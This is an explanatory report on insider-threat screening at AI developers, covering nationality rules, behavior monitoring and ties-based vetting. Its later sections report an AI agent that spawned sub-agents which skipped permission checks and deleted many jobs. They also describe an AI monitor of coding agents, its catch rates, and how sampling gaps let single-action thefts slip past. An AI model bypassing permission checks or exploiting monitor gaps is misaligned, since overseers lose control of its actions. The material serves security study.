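# Screening for Insider Threats at AI Companies: Nationality or Behavior

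## What AI companies are protecting, and the ways they screen their staff

Insider-threat screening means checking and monitoring staff to prevent them from taking a company's technology to a foreign state, a competitor or a business of their own. An insider is anyone with authorized access to the company's systems or premises, including employees, contractors and interns. Almost all insiders are honest, and the few who are not have the same kind of access as the rest.

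The developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google, have the most to lose. They have hired very quickly and employ large numbers of foreign citizens, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in October 2026. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, and some Trump administration officials think employing Chinese nationals at these companies is a security weakness. Besides screening by nationality, companies could monitor what employees do or look into each person's actual connections abroad.

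### What an insider can take

Companies guard their model weights most closely. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Helen Toner leads a Georgetown University research center on technology and security and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said the file for a leading model is several terabytes, so smuggling it out takes some effort but is possible. She said a thief would not need a world-class team, months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it.

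Blueprints are much less useful. Toner noted that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates the great majority of those. Someone with plans for a data center would still need land, electricity and processors.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, compares the theft of training methods with the theft of model weights. A stolen method is useful only to someone who already has the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, but that person can apply it to every model they build afterwards. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Stealing it before it was published would not have given the thief a model to run, but would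 have let them improve every model they trained later. Better methods also reduce the need for hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that a thief of chip secrets needs further resources to build the hardware, while AI is code that others can quickly put to new use. This is true of model weights, but it is true of training methods only if the thief has access to a well-equipped laboratory.

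Insiders can also take strategic information, such as product plans, negotiating positions, and the names of people an executive is about to meet. A rival can use it immediately, though it becomes outdated quickly. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, said in the article carried by Mint that spies may also want employees' personal secrets for blackmail.

A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, and few employees need to handle the raw file. Know-how about methods is spread across code, chat messages and employees' memories, so more people could leak it, and a sentence or two may be enough to convey it. Closely screening a small group could therefore do a lot to protect the weights but not much to protect the methods.

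### Four kinds of insider

US law distinguishes trade-secret theft from economic espionage by who stands to benefit. Trade-secret theft is taking valuable confidential business information, and it doesn't require a foreign government's involvement. Economic espionage is trade-secret theft by someone who intends it to benefit a foreign government or its agent, or knows that it will. Two people could copy the same files and commit different crimes, so it helps to separate insiders by motive.

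Some insiders are entrepreneurs who take files to a start-up. The best-known example is Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose trade-secret convictions are under appeal. These insiders don't need direction from an intelligence service, and may turn to a foreign state only later, for money.

An employee who takes files to a rival may not think of them as stolen. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI. These disputes can arise between two American companies with no foreign government involved. A search for copied files would also miss some of what is taken, since, as Toner observed, researchers who change employers often carry methods in their heads.

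A recruited agent works for someone else, often for pay. In 2022 a US court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private data connected with the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Grievance, ideology and romance can also motivate agents. Instead of recruiting an employee, a patient intelligence service can train its own agent to get a sensitive job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this candidate placement and rate it costly but highly effective.

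A coerced agent acts under threat. The threat may come from the government of the employee's home country, and in the worst cases it extends to relatives. Foreign services can also create leverage by persuading someone to commit a small breach that seems harmless, then revealing that it was a serious offense and threatening exposure unless the person continues. Coerced agents are the hardest kind to recognize in advance because they may have excellent records and no wish to spy. The four kinds can also overlap. For example, when an agent who began spying for money wants to stop, the people paying may turn to threats.

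None of these methods covers the employee who talks too much. The 20 specialists RAND consulted in 2025 consistently put the manipulation of people at the top of their concerns, a category in which they included staff who unknowingly give things away in casual conversation or conference talks. This is expert judgment, not a count of incidents. Such leaks limit what screening can do, because a careless employee has no bad intent for a screener to find.

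### Where a company can act

A company can intervene when it hires someone, when it grants access, while the person works there, and when the person leaves.

At hiring, an employer can confirm identity and work history and check the name against government lists of restricted people and organizations. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on export controls at AI laboratories, proposes checking only legal status and these lists for most foreign employees, with deeper inquiry for those who work with unreleased models and the deepest for the few who could move raw weights. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the Wall Street Journal that checking people once and then trusting them can miss threats that develop over time. This applies to the entrepreneur and the departing employee, who may have had no harmful plans when they were hired.

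When a company grants access, it decides how much any one person could take. Reuters reported in November 2026, in a story NDTV ran as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, that anyone who could open OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because the company kept most of its code in a single store. The store's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI answered that it keeps model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. The usual remedy is compartmentalization, which gives each person access only to the information their job requires. The company then doesn't need to guess who is dishonest, because even a planted spy would reach only one compartment.

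Monitoring covers the time between checks. Some software learns each account's normal activity and flags anything unusual, while other tools block or record transfers of sensitive files. Just Security suggests that AI companies also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a model can generate sensitive information that was never stored in a file. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubted in 2024 that companies could catch everything without constant camera surveillance or searches at the door.

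At departure, the company closes accounts, recovers devices and reminds the person of any confidentiality agreement. It cannot recover what the person remembers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues arrange protective measures in five levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one below. They put exit procedures at level two, among ordinary good practice. Level three, designed to stop insiders and criminal syndicates, adds screening of new hires and automated monitoring of behavior. Level four adds compulsory reporting of relationships and strict rules on foreign travel, and level five adds vetting equivalent to a government security clearance.

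### Nationality, conduct and ties

There are three competing approaches to deciding whom a company should trust at these stages. Nationality-based screening means refusing, limiting or specially scrutinizing people because of their citizenship or country of origin. Behavior-based detection means finding insider threats by what people do, such as unusual access, data transfers, travel, badge use or undisclosed outside work. Ties-based vetting means assessing a person's actual foreign contacts, funding, business interests and obligations, regardless of citizenship.

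Ana Duarte, an invented engineer, is a Brazilian citizen who works on training software at an AI company in San Francisco on a temporary visa. She owns a fifth of her brother's software firm in São Paulo and flies there four times a year. One night last week, she copied 300 design documents to a personal cloud account.

A company that screens by nationality would look at the passport and the visa. The visa matters under export law because it makes Duarte a foreign person, which broadly means someone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder), or a protected refugee or asylee. Giving a foreign person controlled technology inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. If sending the technology to Brazil would require a license, so would showing it to Duarte in San Francisco. The *Deemed Export FAQs* from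 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, explain that the rule governs the release of technology and does not regulate hiring. If Duarte received a green card tomorrow, the rule would no longer apply, even though the shares, the flights and the copied files would be the same.

The department can also impose much broader restrictions. According to Just Security, it required a license for any foreign person to access two Anthropic models from June 12 to June 30, 2026, and Anthropic cut off its own foreign-person employees' access along with everyone else's.

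A company that watches conduct would start with the 300 documents and ask whether Duarte was preparing to leave, or perhaps backing up work before changing laptops. A company that vets ties would start with the brother's firm in São Paulo and ask what it does, who its customers are, whether it has state money behind it, and whether Duarte disclosed the stake. US arms-export rules similarly allow certain transfers where an employer has screened staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and ongoing business or financial ties.

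Suppose a colleague of Duarte's, born in Ohio and with no connections abroad, secretly accepts a job at a rival in Texas and copies the same 300 documents. The copying would be the only warning, since checks of the colleague's passport and foreign ties would find nothing. Suppose instead that Duarte has copied nothing, but officials in another country have begun to threaten a relative who lives there. Monitoring would find nothing yet, while vetting of ties might have shown that Duarte was exposed to pressure.

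### Measuring a screen

Whichever approach a company takes, it flags some people and passes others, and a few terms describe how well it does so. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of them malicious. The base rate, the share of the workforce who are malicious insiders before any screening, is 0.1 percent. If a screen flags four of the five, its sensitivity, the share of real insiders it flags, is 80 percent. If it also flags 50 of the 4,995 innocent staff, each of them is a false positive, and the screen's false-positive rate, the share of innocent people it flags, is about 1 percent.

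Precision is the share of flagged people who are real insiders. Here it is four out of 54, or about 7 percent, even though the screen flags 80 percent of insiders and only 1 percent of innocent people. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the warning sign is in an insider as in an innocent person. Here it is 80 percent divided by 1 percent, or 80.

### How screening tightened

On June 19, 2024, the Financial Times reported that companies including Google and OpenAI had begun to vet staff and recruits more tightly, fearing that foreign governments would use compromised workers to reach their data. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, had urged some of the companies it invests in to do the same, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. The report also noted concern about growing xenophobia in an industry with many skilled workers of Asian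 ancestry. A company that rejects no one over nationality could still leave American citizens of Chinese descent under suspicion.

A year later the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had tightened control of sensitive information and added further vetting, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The effort sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. Training on a competitor's output requires access to the product but not an insider, so vetting staff could not have prevented it.

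By 2026 companies were also training employees to recognize approaches from spies. OpenAI told staff about a spy who repeatedly came to a San Francisco playground with a child, tried to befriend an employee there and asked about work. The company advised staff to leave clothing with its logo at home, use privacy screens on public transit and wipe whiteboards, and it warned of agents who offer money or romance. Anthropic and Google gave their employees similar warnings, according to the article in Mint. OpenAI's sessions had begun before October 2026, when federal agents arrested one of its engineers on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room. This training treats employees as targets, and it may well help against recruitment, coercion and careless talk, but it offers little protection against someone who has already decided to leave with the files.

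Limits on access affect that person more directly, and OpenAI has also been working on its internal systems. In August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, a person familiar with the change told Reuters.

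## The case for restricting access by nationality

Supporters of nationality rules argue that the Chinese government can pressure its citizens in ways that an American employer cannot see or offset, and that nobody can take back a stolen model. They can hold this view without believing that most Chinese employees are disloyal. Nearly all of the debate concerns China, but the same reasoning would apply to any state that punishes people at home for what their relatives do abroad.

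### How the argument runs

The argument begins with Chinese law. In a June 2026 letter to the Energy Department, Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked how the department accounted for China's National Intelligence Law. They said the law obliges all Chinese citizens, wherever they live, to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026).

A legal duty would not by itself compel someone who lives in California, so the argument also needs a means of enforcement, such as pressure through relatives in China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, describes this pressure based on what intelligence professionals told its authors. It typically starts with small punishments, such as limits on a relative's healthcare or career, and can escalate to confiscation of assets, the imprisonment or disappearance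 of relatives, and physical intimidation in the United States.

Lin Yue, a hypothetical engineer and Chinese citizen, has worked at an AI company in San Francisco for six years. Her mother lives in Chengdu and has diabetes. A stranger tells Lin that her mother's treatment depends on Lin's help. Until then, Lin has done nothing for monitoring software to detect. Afterwards, she may need to act only once, and after six years she knows what would look normal.

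If an insider copies the model weights, the company cannot undo the loss. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks stressed this in an April 2026 letter to AI companies, reprinted in full in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). They compared the theft of weights to the theft of a finished product rather than a blueprint. Harris and Harris wrote that the victim would immediately lose its entire lead in pretraining, the long first stage of building a model.

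Eleven Republican senators, including Cotton and Lee, rejected vetting as a solution in a January 2026 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, published by Senator Tom Cotton's office as *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026). They said that more Chinese nationals come to the national laboratories than the department's counterintelligence office can vet, and that vetting will probably miss links to the Chinese Communist Party because China works to hide them. A good investigator would ask Lin about her family, but even a scientist with no Party links could later face compulsion. If neither vetting nor monitoring is reliable, the only sure protection is to exclude anyone Beijing could coerce from the most sensitive work.

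Suppose that the theft of a model would cost $10 billion, and that Lin's chance of stealing it each year is one in 10,000 higher than her replacement's. Excluding her from the role then avoids an expected loss of $1 million a year. If replacing her costs less than that, the company saves money on average. The calculation uses the difference between their risks because the replacement could also take a bribe or leave to found a start-up. Nobody has measured that difference. The case is strongest for the few jobs that involve handling raw weights, where one person could do enormous damage, and it weakens quickly for other jobs.

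### Scrutiny, barred roles and hiring bans

People who accept this argument propose quite different policies. Some would let Lin hold any job but subject her to closer checks because of her citizenship. Others would let the company hire her but bar her from roles with access to the weights. Still others would ban the company from hiring her.

The eleven senators wanted something close to a full ban, though at the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories rather than at private companies. They urged Wright to deny Chinese nationals access to any laboratory site, information or technology in order to protect the Genesis Mission, a program that President Trump launched in November 2025 to use the laboratories in the AI race with China. The department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal year 2024, not counting green-card holders. Cotton and Lee gave newer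 figures in June: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 employees in fiscal year 2025. Neither letter identifies a theft by any of these Chinese nationals.

Cotton had already introduced the GATE Act in March 2025. It would keep scientists from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba out of the laboratories unless the department and the intelligence agencies granted a waiver, according to his office's *Cotton, Colleagues*. The waiver turns the ban into a strong presumption and brings back the individual vetting that the January letter called inadequate. Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking the bill in June 2026, according to Senator Mike Lee's office in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026).

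Grassley and Banks wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab to ask how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many of them had privileged access to weights. They also asked which roles, if any, each company considered too sensitive for Chinese nationals to hold, how it handled vetting and monitoring, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, the senators also offered to help companies close security gaps.

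The two senators' question about roles suggests that companies should bar some people, although the senators did not demand it. A company that answers "none" may feel it has to defend itself to Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Private employers must also consider employment-discrimination law.

Grassley and Banks relied on an April 2025 report that they did not name. Their summary closely matches *America's Superintelligence Project*, for which Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists. Both documents describe Chinese intelligence as targeting ethnic Chinese people as a matter of national policy, and stress pressure through family and money. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) also used the Harris report to argue that leading AI companies are badly protected.

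Harris and Harris are as alarmed as the senators, and believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Yet they do not call for a nationality ban. They want a government-backed project that continuously monitors staff and runs intense background checks, including questions about where relatives live. They propose a faster and more thorough clearance process than the government's current one, which they say misses much publicly available information. They would also expand the Limited Access Authorization program, which helps national laboratories employ foreign citizens. These measures combine extra scrutiny with ties-based vetting.

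Humans First, an advocacy group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, raised the issue publicly in November 2026. Its chair, Amy Kremer, called the presence of foreign nationals at AI companies part of a national security threat, according to Mint. Kremer's concern goes beyond model weights, since a spy could also learn what a company is working on and who its partners are. In the remarks Mint quoted, Kremer proposed no specific rule on hiring or access.

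### What the National Intelligence Law requires

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* in June 2017. Article 7 says that organizations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law." Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require that help. Under Article 28, people who obstruct intelligence work face a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, and criminal prosecution in serious cases.

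Other articles set limits, at least on paper. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights, Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers, and Article 27 lets people report abuses. The law also provides for rewards, compensation and resettlement for people who help, and for protection if they or their close relatives come under threat.

Article 10 allows the agencies to work both at home and abroad, but no article states whether a citizen's duty to help applies abroad, so lawyers and analysts disagree about people like Lin. Hanna Carlsson, an analyst with the Swedish National China Centre, concluded in *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025) that the law reaches Chinese citizens who live in other countries. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling reached the same conclusion in *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), but it worked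 from an English version and from principles of international law, and did not attempt to interpret the text as a Chinese court would. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun advised Huawei in 2018 that the law's territorial jurisdiction did not extend to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Huawei had an interest in that answer because it was trying to reassure foreign governments.

Another disagreement is about what help the law can demand. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, read it as a move from defense to offense. An earlier counterespionage law had mainly required citizens to prevent spying against China, whereas this one repeatedly obliges them to assist intelligence work. Tanner pointed out that the law never defines "intelligence" or gives anyone an explicit right to refuse. It does not define "obstruction" either, so officials might treat a simple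 refusal as a crime.

Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University defended the law in the Financial Times, writing that Article 7 does not authorize pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. A 2019 article in The Diplomat replied that Gu might have encouraged the opposite conclusion by accepting that citizens have a duty to support intelligence work.

Writing for China Law Translate in 2024, Jeremy Daum doubted that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law was ever meant to make citizens gather or hand over information, and noted that it has no enforcement mechanism of its own. He thought Article 11, which concerns threats to China that involve foreign groups, was the best clue to what the law means by intelligence. A Californian company's training methods seem unlikely to fit that description. But Daum also thought people would find it very difficult to refuse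 a direct request from the security services, whatever the law said.

US officials have sometimes made narrower claims than Cotton and Lee. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a federal agency, warned that the law might force "locally employed" Chinese nationals at American companies to assist. That phrase more naturally describes staff in China than an engineer in San Francisco.

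The broad reading of the law is better supported on how far the duty reaches, but the narrow one raises real doubt about what the duty requires. Neither settles much about Lin, because the danger she faces does not depend on the law's wording. Canada's intelligence service found in *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* that the law mostly gave official approval to established practices, including compelling Chinese citizens to cooperate. Carlsson went further and argued that the obligation rests on power and custom rather than on any statute. If so, repealing the law would leave Lin just as exposed.

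*How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argued that the only prudent response to the law was to treat all Chinese citizens and companies as potential collectors of intelligence. Yet the article also said that law cannot restrain a party that holds itself above it. Such a government could threaten a person's family without Article 7, but only if the family is within its reach, and not every Chinese citizen has close relatives who are. This weakens the case for inferring risk from nationality on the basis of the law.

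### The evidence that coercion happens

Harris and Harris's evidence of coercion comes largely from interviews with people they do not name. A former senior national security executive told them that Chinese students at a Berkeley dormitory panicked when a power cut took down the internet, because they could not make a compulsory check-in and feared that relatives would lose medicine or permission to travel. The executive had heard the story from counterintelligence staff, who had heard it from a dormitory assistant. If the story is accurate, it is striking evidence of control over students, but it does not involve a company or a theft.

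A former senior intelligence official also told Harris and Harris of non-public cases in which unpublished Google research reached China and became available to university students there. The official did not say that anyone had been threatened, and an employee might have sold the research or hackers might have taken it. In their discussion of personnel security, Harris and Harris do not name any AI company employee whom Chinese officials coerced into stealing.

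Grassley and Banks cited the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, and described Chinese programs that offer researchers salaries, funding and laboratory space. Their example points to reward rather than threats as the motive. A court has since set aside Ding's economic-espionage convictions, so the example no longer shows that an insider stole for the Chinese state.

Supporters can fairly answer that coerced employees would seldom appear in public records, since Lin would have good reason to keep quiet and her employer might too. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how common coercion is, which leaves a serious gap in an argument for excluding thousands of people. The result of the arithmetic above depends on how much likelier Lin is than her replacement to steal. If the difference were one in a million rather than one in 10,000, excluding her would avoid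 an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and the company would do better to keep her.

### Whom a passport rule reaches and whom it misses

Suppose Lin has two colleagues. The first was also born in Chengdu, became a US citizen ten years ago, and has a father who lives on the same street as Lin's mother. The second is a Chinese citizen whose parents and sister have moved to Canada, and who owns nothing in China. A rule against Chinese nationals would exclude Lin and the second colleague but not the first, who is probably much easier to threaten than the second.

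Harris and Harris recognize this problem, writing that China also pressures some US citizens of Chinese origin, particularly those with family or financial ties to the mainland. Former defense and intelligence officers told them that Chinese intelligence prioritizes ethnicity rather than nationality. Carlsson likewise warns that giving up Chinese citizenship does not guarantee safety. She cites Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who, according to Chinese authorities, has resumed his Chinese citizenship. Screening by ethnicity, which none of the senators proposed, would not fix the rule, because it would put millions of Americans under suspicion for their ancestry and still not identify who has relatives or property in China.

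The rule also does nothing about insiders who act without being threatened, such as an American who takes files to a rival. It would not have applied to Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer charged over the hidden recorder. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States. Even a bar on all foreign persons would not have excluded him, because export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

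Supporters' best reply is that a nationality rule doesn't have to catch everyone. It could be worth having if it removes one serious risk from a few jobs, and a passport takes minutes to check while family ties may take weeks to investigate. This argument has some force when an employer has many people to screen, but less for the small group who can reach raw weights, because a company could investigate each of them properly. The senators' warning that China conceals affiliations also applies mainly to party links, and Lin has no obvious reason to hide that her mother lives in Chengdu.

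Barring Chinese citizens from only a few weight-handling roles would also leave training methods exposed. Harris and Harris report that researchers at leading companies believe a single insight can make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. To protect such knowledge by restricting access by nationality, a company would have to exclude Chinese citizens from most of its research, which comes close to a hiring ban. One senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading American laboratories were foreign-born and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris accept that tighter security would slow these companies' work and cause them to lose some of their most capable people. They write that falling behind China for that reason would be as bad as falling behind because of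 theft.

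## The case for watching conduct, and how detection works

To steal a file, someone must open it, copy it and get the copy out of the company, and computers can record each step. The record looks the same whatever the thief's nationality. With behavior-based detection, the company can therefore catch an engineer leaving for a rival, or an agent working for a foreign government, without knowing in advance which kind of insider it has.

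The case for watching conduct depends on records, and a computer records an act only if the company has set it up to do so. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's second risk report, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm this without a record.

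People also choose which records to follow up. A reviewer who sees a foreign name next to an alert may judge it more harshly, and nationality would then still influence the result. A company can reduce this risk by hiding names until someone has decided whether to investigate the alert.

### Logs, baselines and scores

A log entry is a line a computer writes when something happens. It typically gives the account, device, file, action and time, and the destination of any data. Companies collect these entries in one place from code stores, document systems, laptops, printers and the servers that hold model weights. One theft may leave a single entry in each of several systems. Opening a file at 11 p.m. means little by itself, but is more suspicious if the same account connected a portable drive five minutes later.

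Software then works out what is normal for each person, often from the previous few months, and for a group of peers who do similar work. The personal baseline keeps an engineer who always works at night from looking unusual. Comparing people with their peers accounts for deadlines that make a whole team busy at once, and it gives the software a baseline for new employees.

The simplest score measures how far a day lies from the baseline:

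z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's figure, such as the number of documents opened, μ is the person's average, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the figure usually varies from day to day. A score of 3 means that today's figure is three standard deviations above the person's average.

Suppose that Ana Duarte, the invented engineer who copied 300 design documents to a personal cloud account, normally opens 12 such documents a day, with a standard deviation of 6. Her score that night is (300 − 12) / 6, or 48. But her team was closing down a project that week, and its members opened an average of 150 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 75, so her score relative to her peers is only 2.

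A score of 48 should not be read as a probability, because file counts do not follow a bell curve. Most days are quiet and a few have enormous counts. Designers often take logarithms of the counts, or rank each day among the person's earlier days, so that one busy afternoon does not outweigh everything else.

Two ordinary figures can also make a strange pair. File access and hours worked usually rise together, so a score should take account of the correlation between them, ρ. A standard way to do this is the Mahalanobis distance, D, which for two signals is:

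D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.8. Someone who opens many more files than usual (z₁ = 2) and works much longer than usual (z₂ = 2) gets a distance of about 2.1, which is unremarkable. Someone who opens just as many files but works much less than usual (z₂ = −2) gets 6.3. A script copying the files might explain that pattern.

Newer systems may train a model to predict what each person will do next and score each action by how improbable it was under the model. The score is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the action. An action with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 scores 6.9.

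AI agents have made all of these baselines harder to maintain. An agent working under an employee's account may routinely open thousands of files at 3 a.m. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that traditional access and monitoring methods were not built for. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a paper on AI models inside government agencies, argues that the risk from a model with the wrong goals can be functionally indistinguishable from the risk from human staff, and that existing insider programs have yet to adapt. An AI company has to record whether the person or the agent acted, and give each its own baseline.

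### Watching the exits

Data-loss prevention software monitors uploads, email attachments, printing, portable drives and the use of personal accounts for sensitive material leaving the company. It can block a transfer, warn the employee or just record it. It recognizes sensitive material by a label on the file, by particular words, or by a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a passage of text or data. Fingerprints of many short passages let the software recognize part of a document, but they fail if someone rewords the document or turns it into a picture.

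Other signals come from outside the files:

- Badge records can contradict login records. If a badge opens an office door in San Francisco while its owner's account logs in from another country, someone else has the badge or the password.
- Travel matters mainly when it conflicts with what the employee reported, such as a login from a country that the person did not mention.
- Resignation changes the meaning of what came before. When someone gives notice, a company can go back through the previous weeks and look again at copying that seemed harmless at the time.

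If the software adds points for every trip to China or Brazil, employees with relatives there will have higher scores every year, and the company will in effect be screening by national origin. Comparing each employee's travel with their own past travel avoids much of this. Four flights a year to São Paulo are normal for Duarte, so they wouldn't raise Duarte's score.

### One alert, from log entry to decision

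At 11:40 on a Tuesday night, the data-loss tool on Duarte's laptop records her account uploading 300 files to a personal cloud service. The company has set the tool to record such uploads rather than block them. The scoring software flags that she has never used this service at work and that the count is 48 standard deviations above her own average and 2 above her team's. The combination puts the alert near the top of the next morning's list.

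An analyst looks first for an innocent explanation. The team's project is closing, which explains the number of files but not the personal account, since Duarte's colleagues copied theirs to the company's archive. The IT department was due to replace her laptop on Wednesday. Human resources has no record of her resigning. Most of the files are old, but ten describe a training method that the company has not published.

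Because of those ten files, the analyst passes the case to an investigator, who preserves the logs before anyone speaks to Duarte. If Duarte had recently accepted a job at a rival, the company would probably suspend her access, copy the laptop's contents and call its lawyers. Instead, the investigator asks her about the upload, and she says she was backing up her work before the new laptop came. The timing of the upload fits her explanation. The company has her delete the files, records a breach of policy and watches her account more closely for three months.

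The company still cannot see what happened inside the personal account between Tuesday night and the deletion, so its decision is reasonable but may be wrong. It did not need to know her citizenship to make that decision. Her share in her brother's software firm did not raise the alert, but an investigator who knew about it would have asked whether the firm had any use for those ten documents.

These investigations take skills that software companies have not traditionally hired for. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies have begun recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA.

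Reviewers also get tired. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) notes that employees who must approve commands from coding agents are weak reviewers, probably because almost every command is harmless and they stop being careful. Anthropic also found that, in some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. An analyst who has cleared a hundred innocent uploads may well dismiss a correct warning about the next one.

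### What tests have shown

The CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University did much of the early research. In 2011 its researchers published a model of intellectual-property theft, based on 48 cases, that described two patterns: a person acting alone who felt entitled to work they had helped to create, and a leader who recruited others, often to start a business or help a competitor. Many of the thieves in CERT's case files took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. CERT turned this into a simple detection rule that searched the final 30 days of a departing employee's email for large volumes sent outside the organization.

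These cases made the resignation signal credible, but they include only thieves who were caught. People who stole slowly, years before they left, may be missing because nobody noticed them.

Companies rarely share their logs, so CERT also created artificial ones. A widely used version simulates the logins, emails, web visits, file copies and portable drive use of 1,000 employees over 17 months, and 70 of those employees are malicious insiders. In one scenario, an employee who has never worked late or used a portable drive starts doing both, uploads data to a leak site and soon leaves the company. In another, an employee looks for jobs with competitors, then copies far more than usual to a portable drive before leaving.

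In 2017 a team led by Aaron Tuor tested neural networks on a later version, with 4,000 simulated employees and only five insiders. The networks learned normal behavior from data that didn't identify the insiders. On average, the malicious activity ranked at about the 95th percentile for strangeness. That would save analysts a lot of reading, but many innocent events would still rank higher. A later section covers what that means when insiders are rare.

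A 2025 study by Jiongchi Yu and colleagues tested existing detection methods on harder data. Their system, Chimera, used AI agents to play the staff of a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution, and included 15 kinds of insider attack. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and equals 1 when a method finds every insider event and flags nothing else. The methods averaged 0.99 on CERT's data and 0.83 on Chimera's.

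The drop suggests that the detection methods had learned patterns specific to CERT's simulation as well as patterns of theft. Chimera is also a simulation, so 0.83 is not an estimate of how the same tools would do at OpenAI or Google. An artificial data set contains only the thefts that its designers thought of. Its honest employees usually behave more regularly than real ones, who change teams, forget passwords and back up their work at midnight, so a false-positive rate measured on them is a poor guide to a real office. The simulated thieves also do not change their behavior to avoid the detector, as a real thief who knew how it worked could. Good results on such data can show that a method finds a known pattern, and poor results can rule a method out. Only tests on a company's own traffic, with colleagues playing the thief, could show much about sensitivity there.

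Anthropic has published a test closer to that kind, although it concerns AI agents rather than employees. In the system it described in February 2026, one AI model supervised the company's coding agents. For more than 90 percent of employees, the model checked at least 10 percent of their agents' code edits and commands, reading the whole sequence of actions up to that point each time. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model removed common false positives, another tool summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

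Anthropic tested the supervising model on four sets of examples:

| Examples | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks in artificial transcripts | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real transcripts that staff altered by hand | 5 | 100% |

These sensitivities are high, but they apply only to what the supervisor reads. If a theft took only one action, nothing ran after it, and the supervisor read one action in ten, a 91 percent detector would catch about 9 percent of such thefts. Anthropic did not test the second model, which could discard a correct alarm, and it called the exercise an early pilot. An agent's transcript also records every step and much of the reasoning behind it, whereas an employee's logs show only actions, so employees' conduct is likely to be harder to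 interpret.

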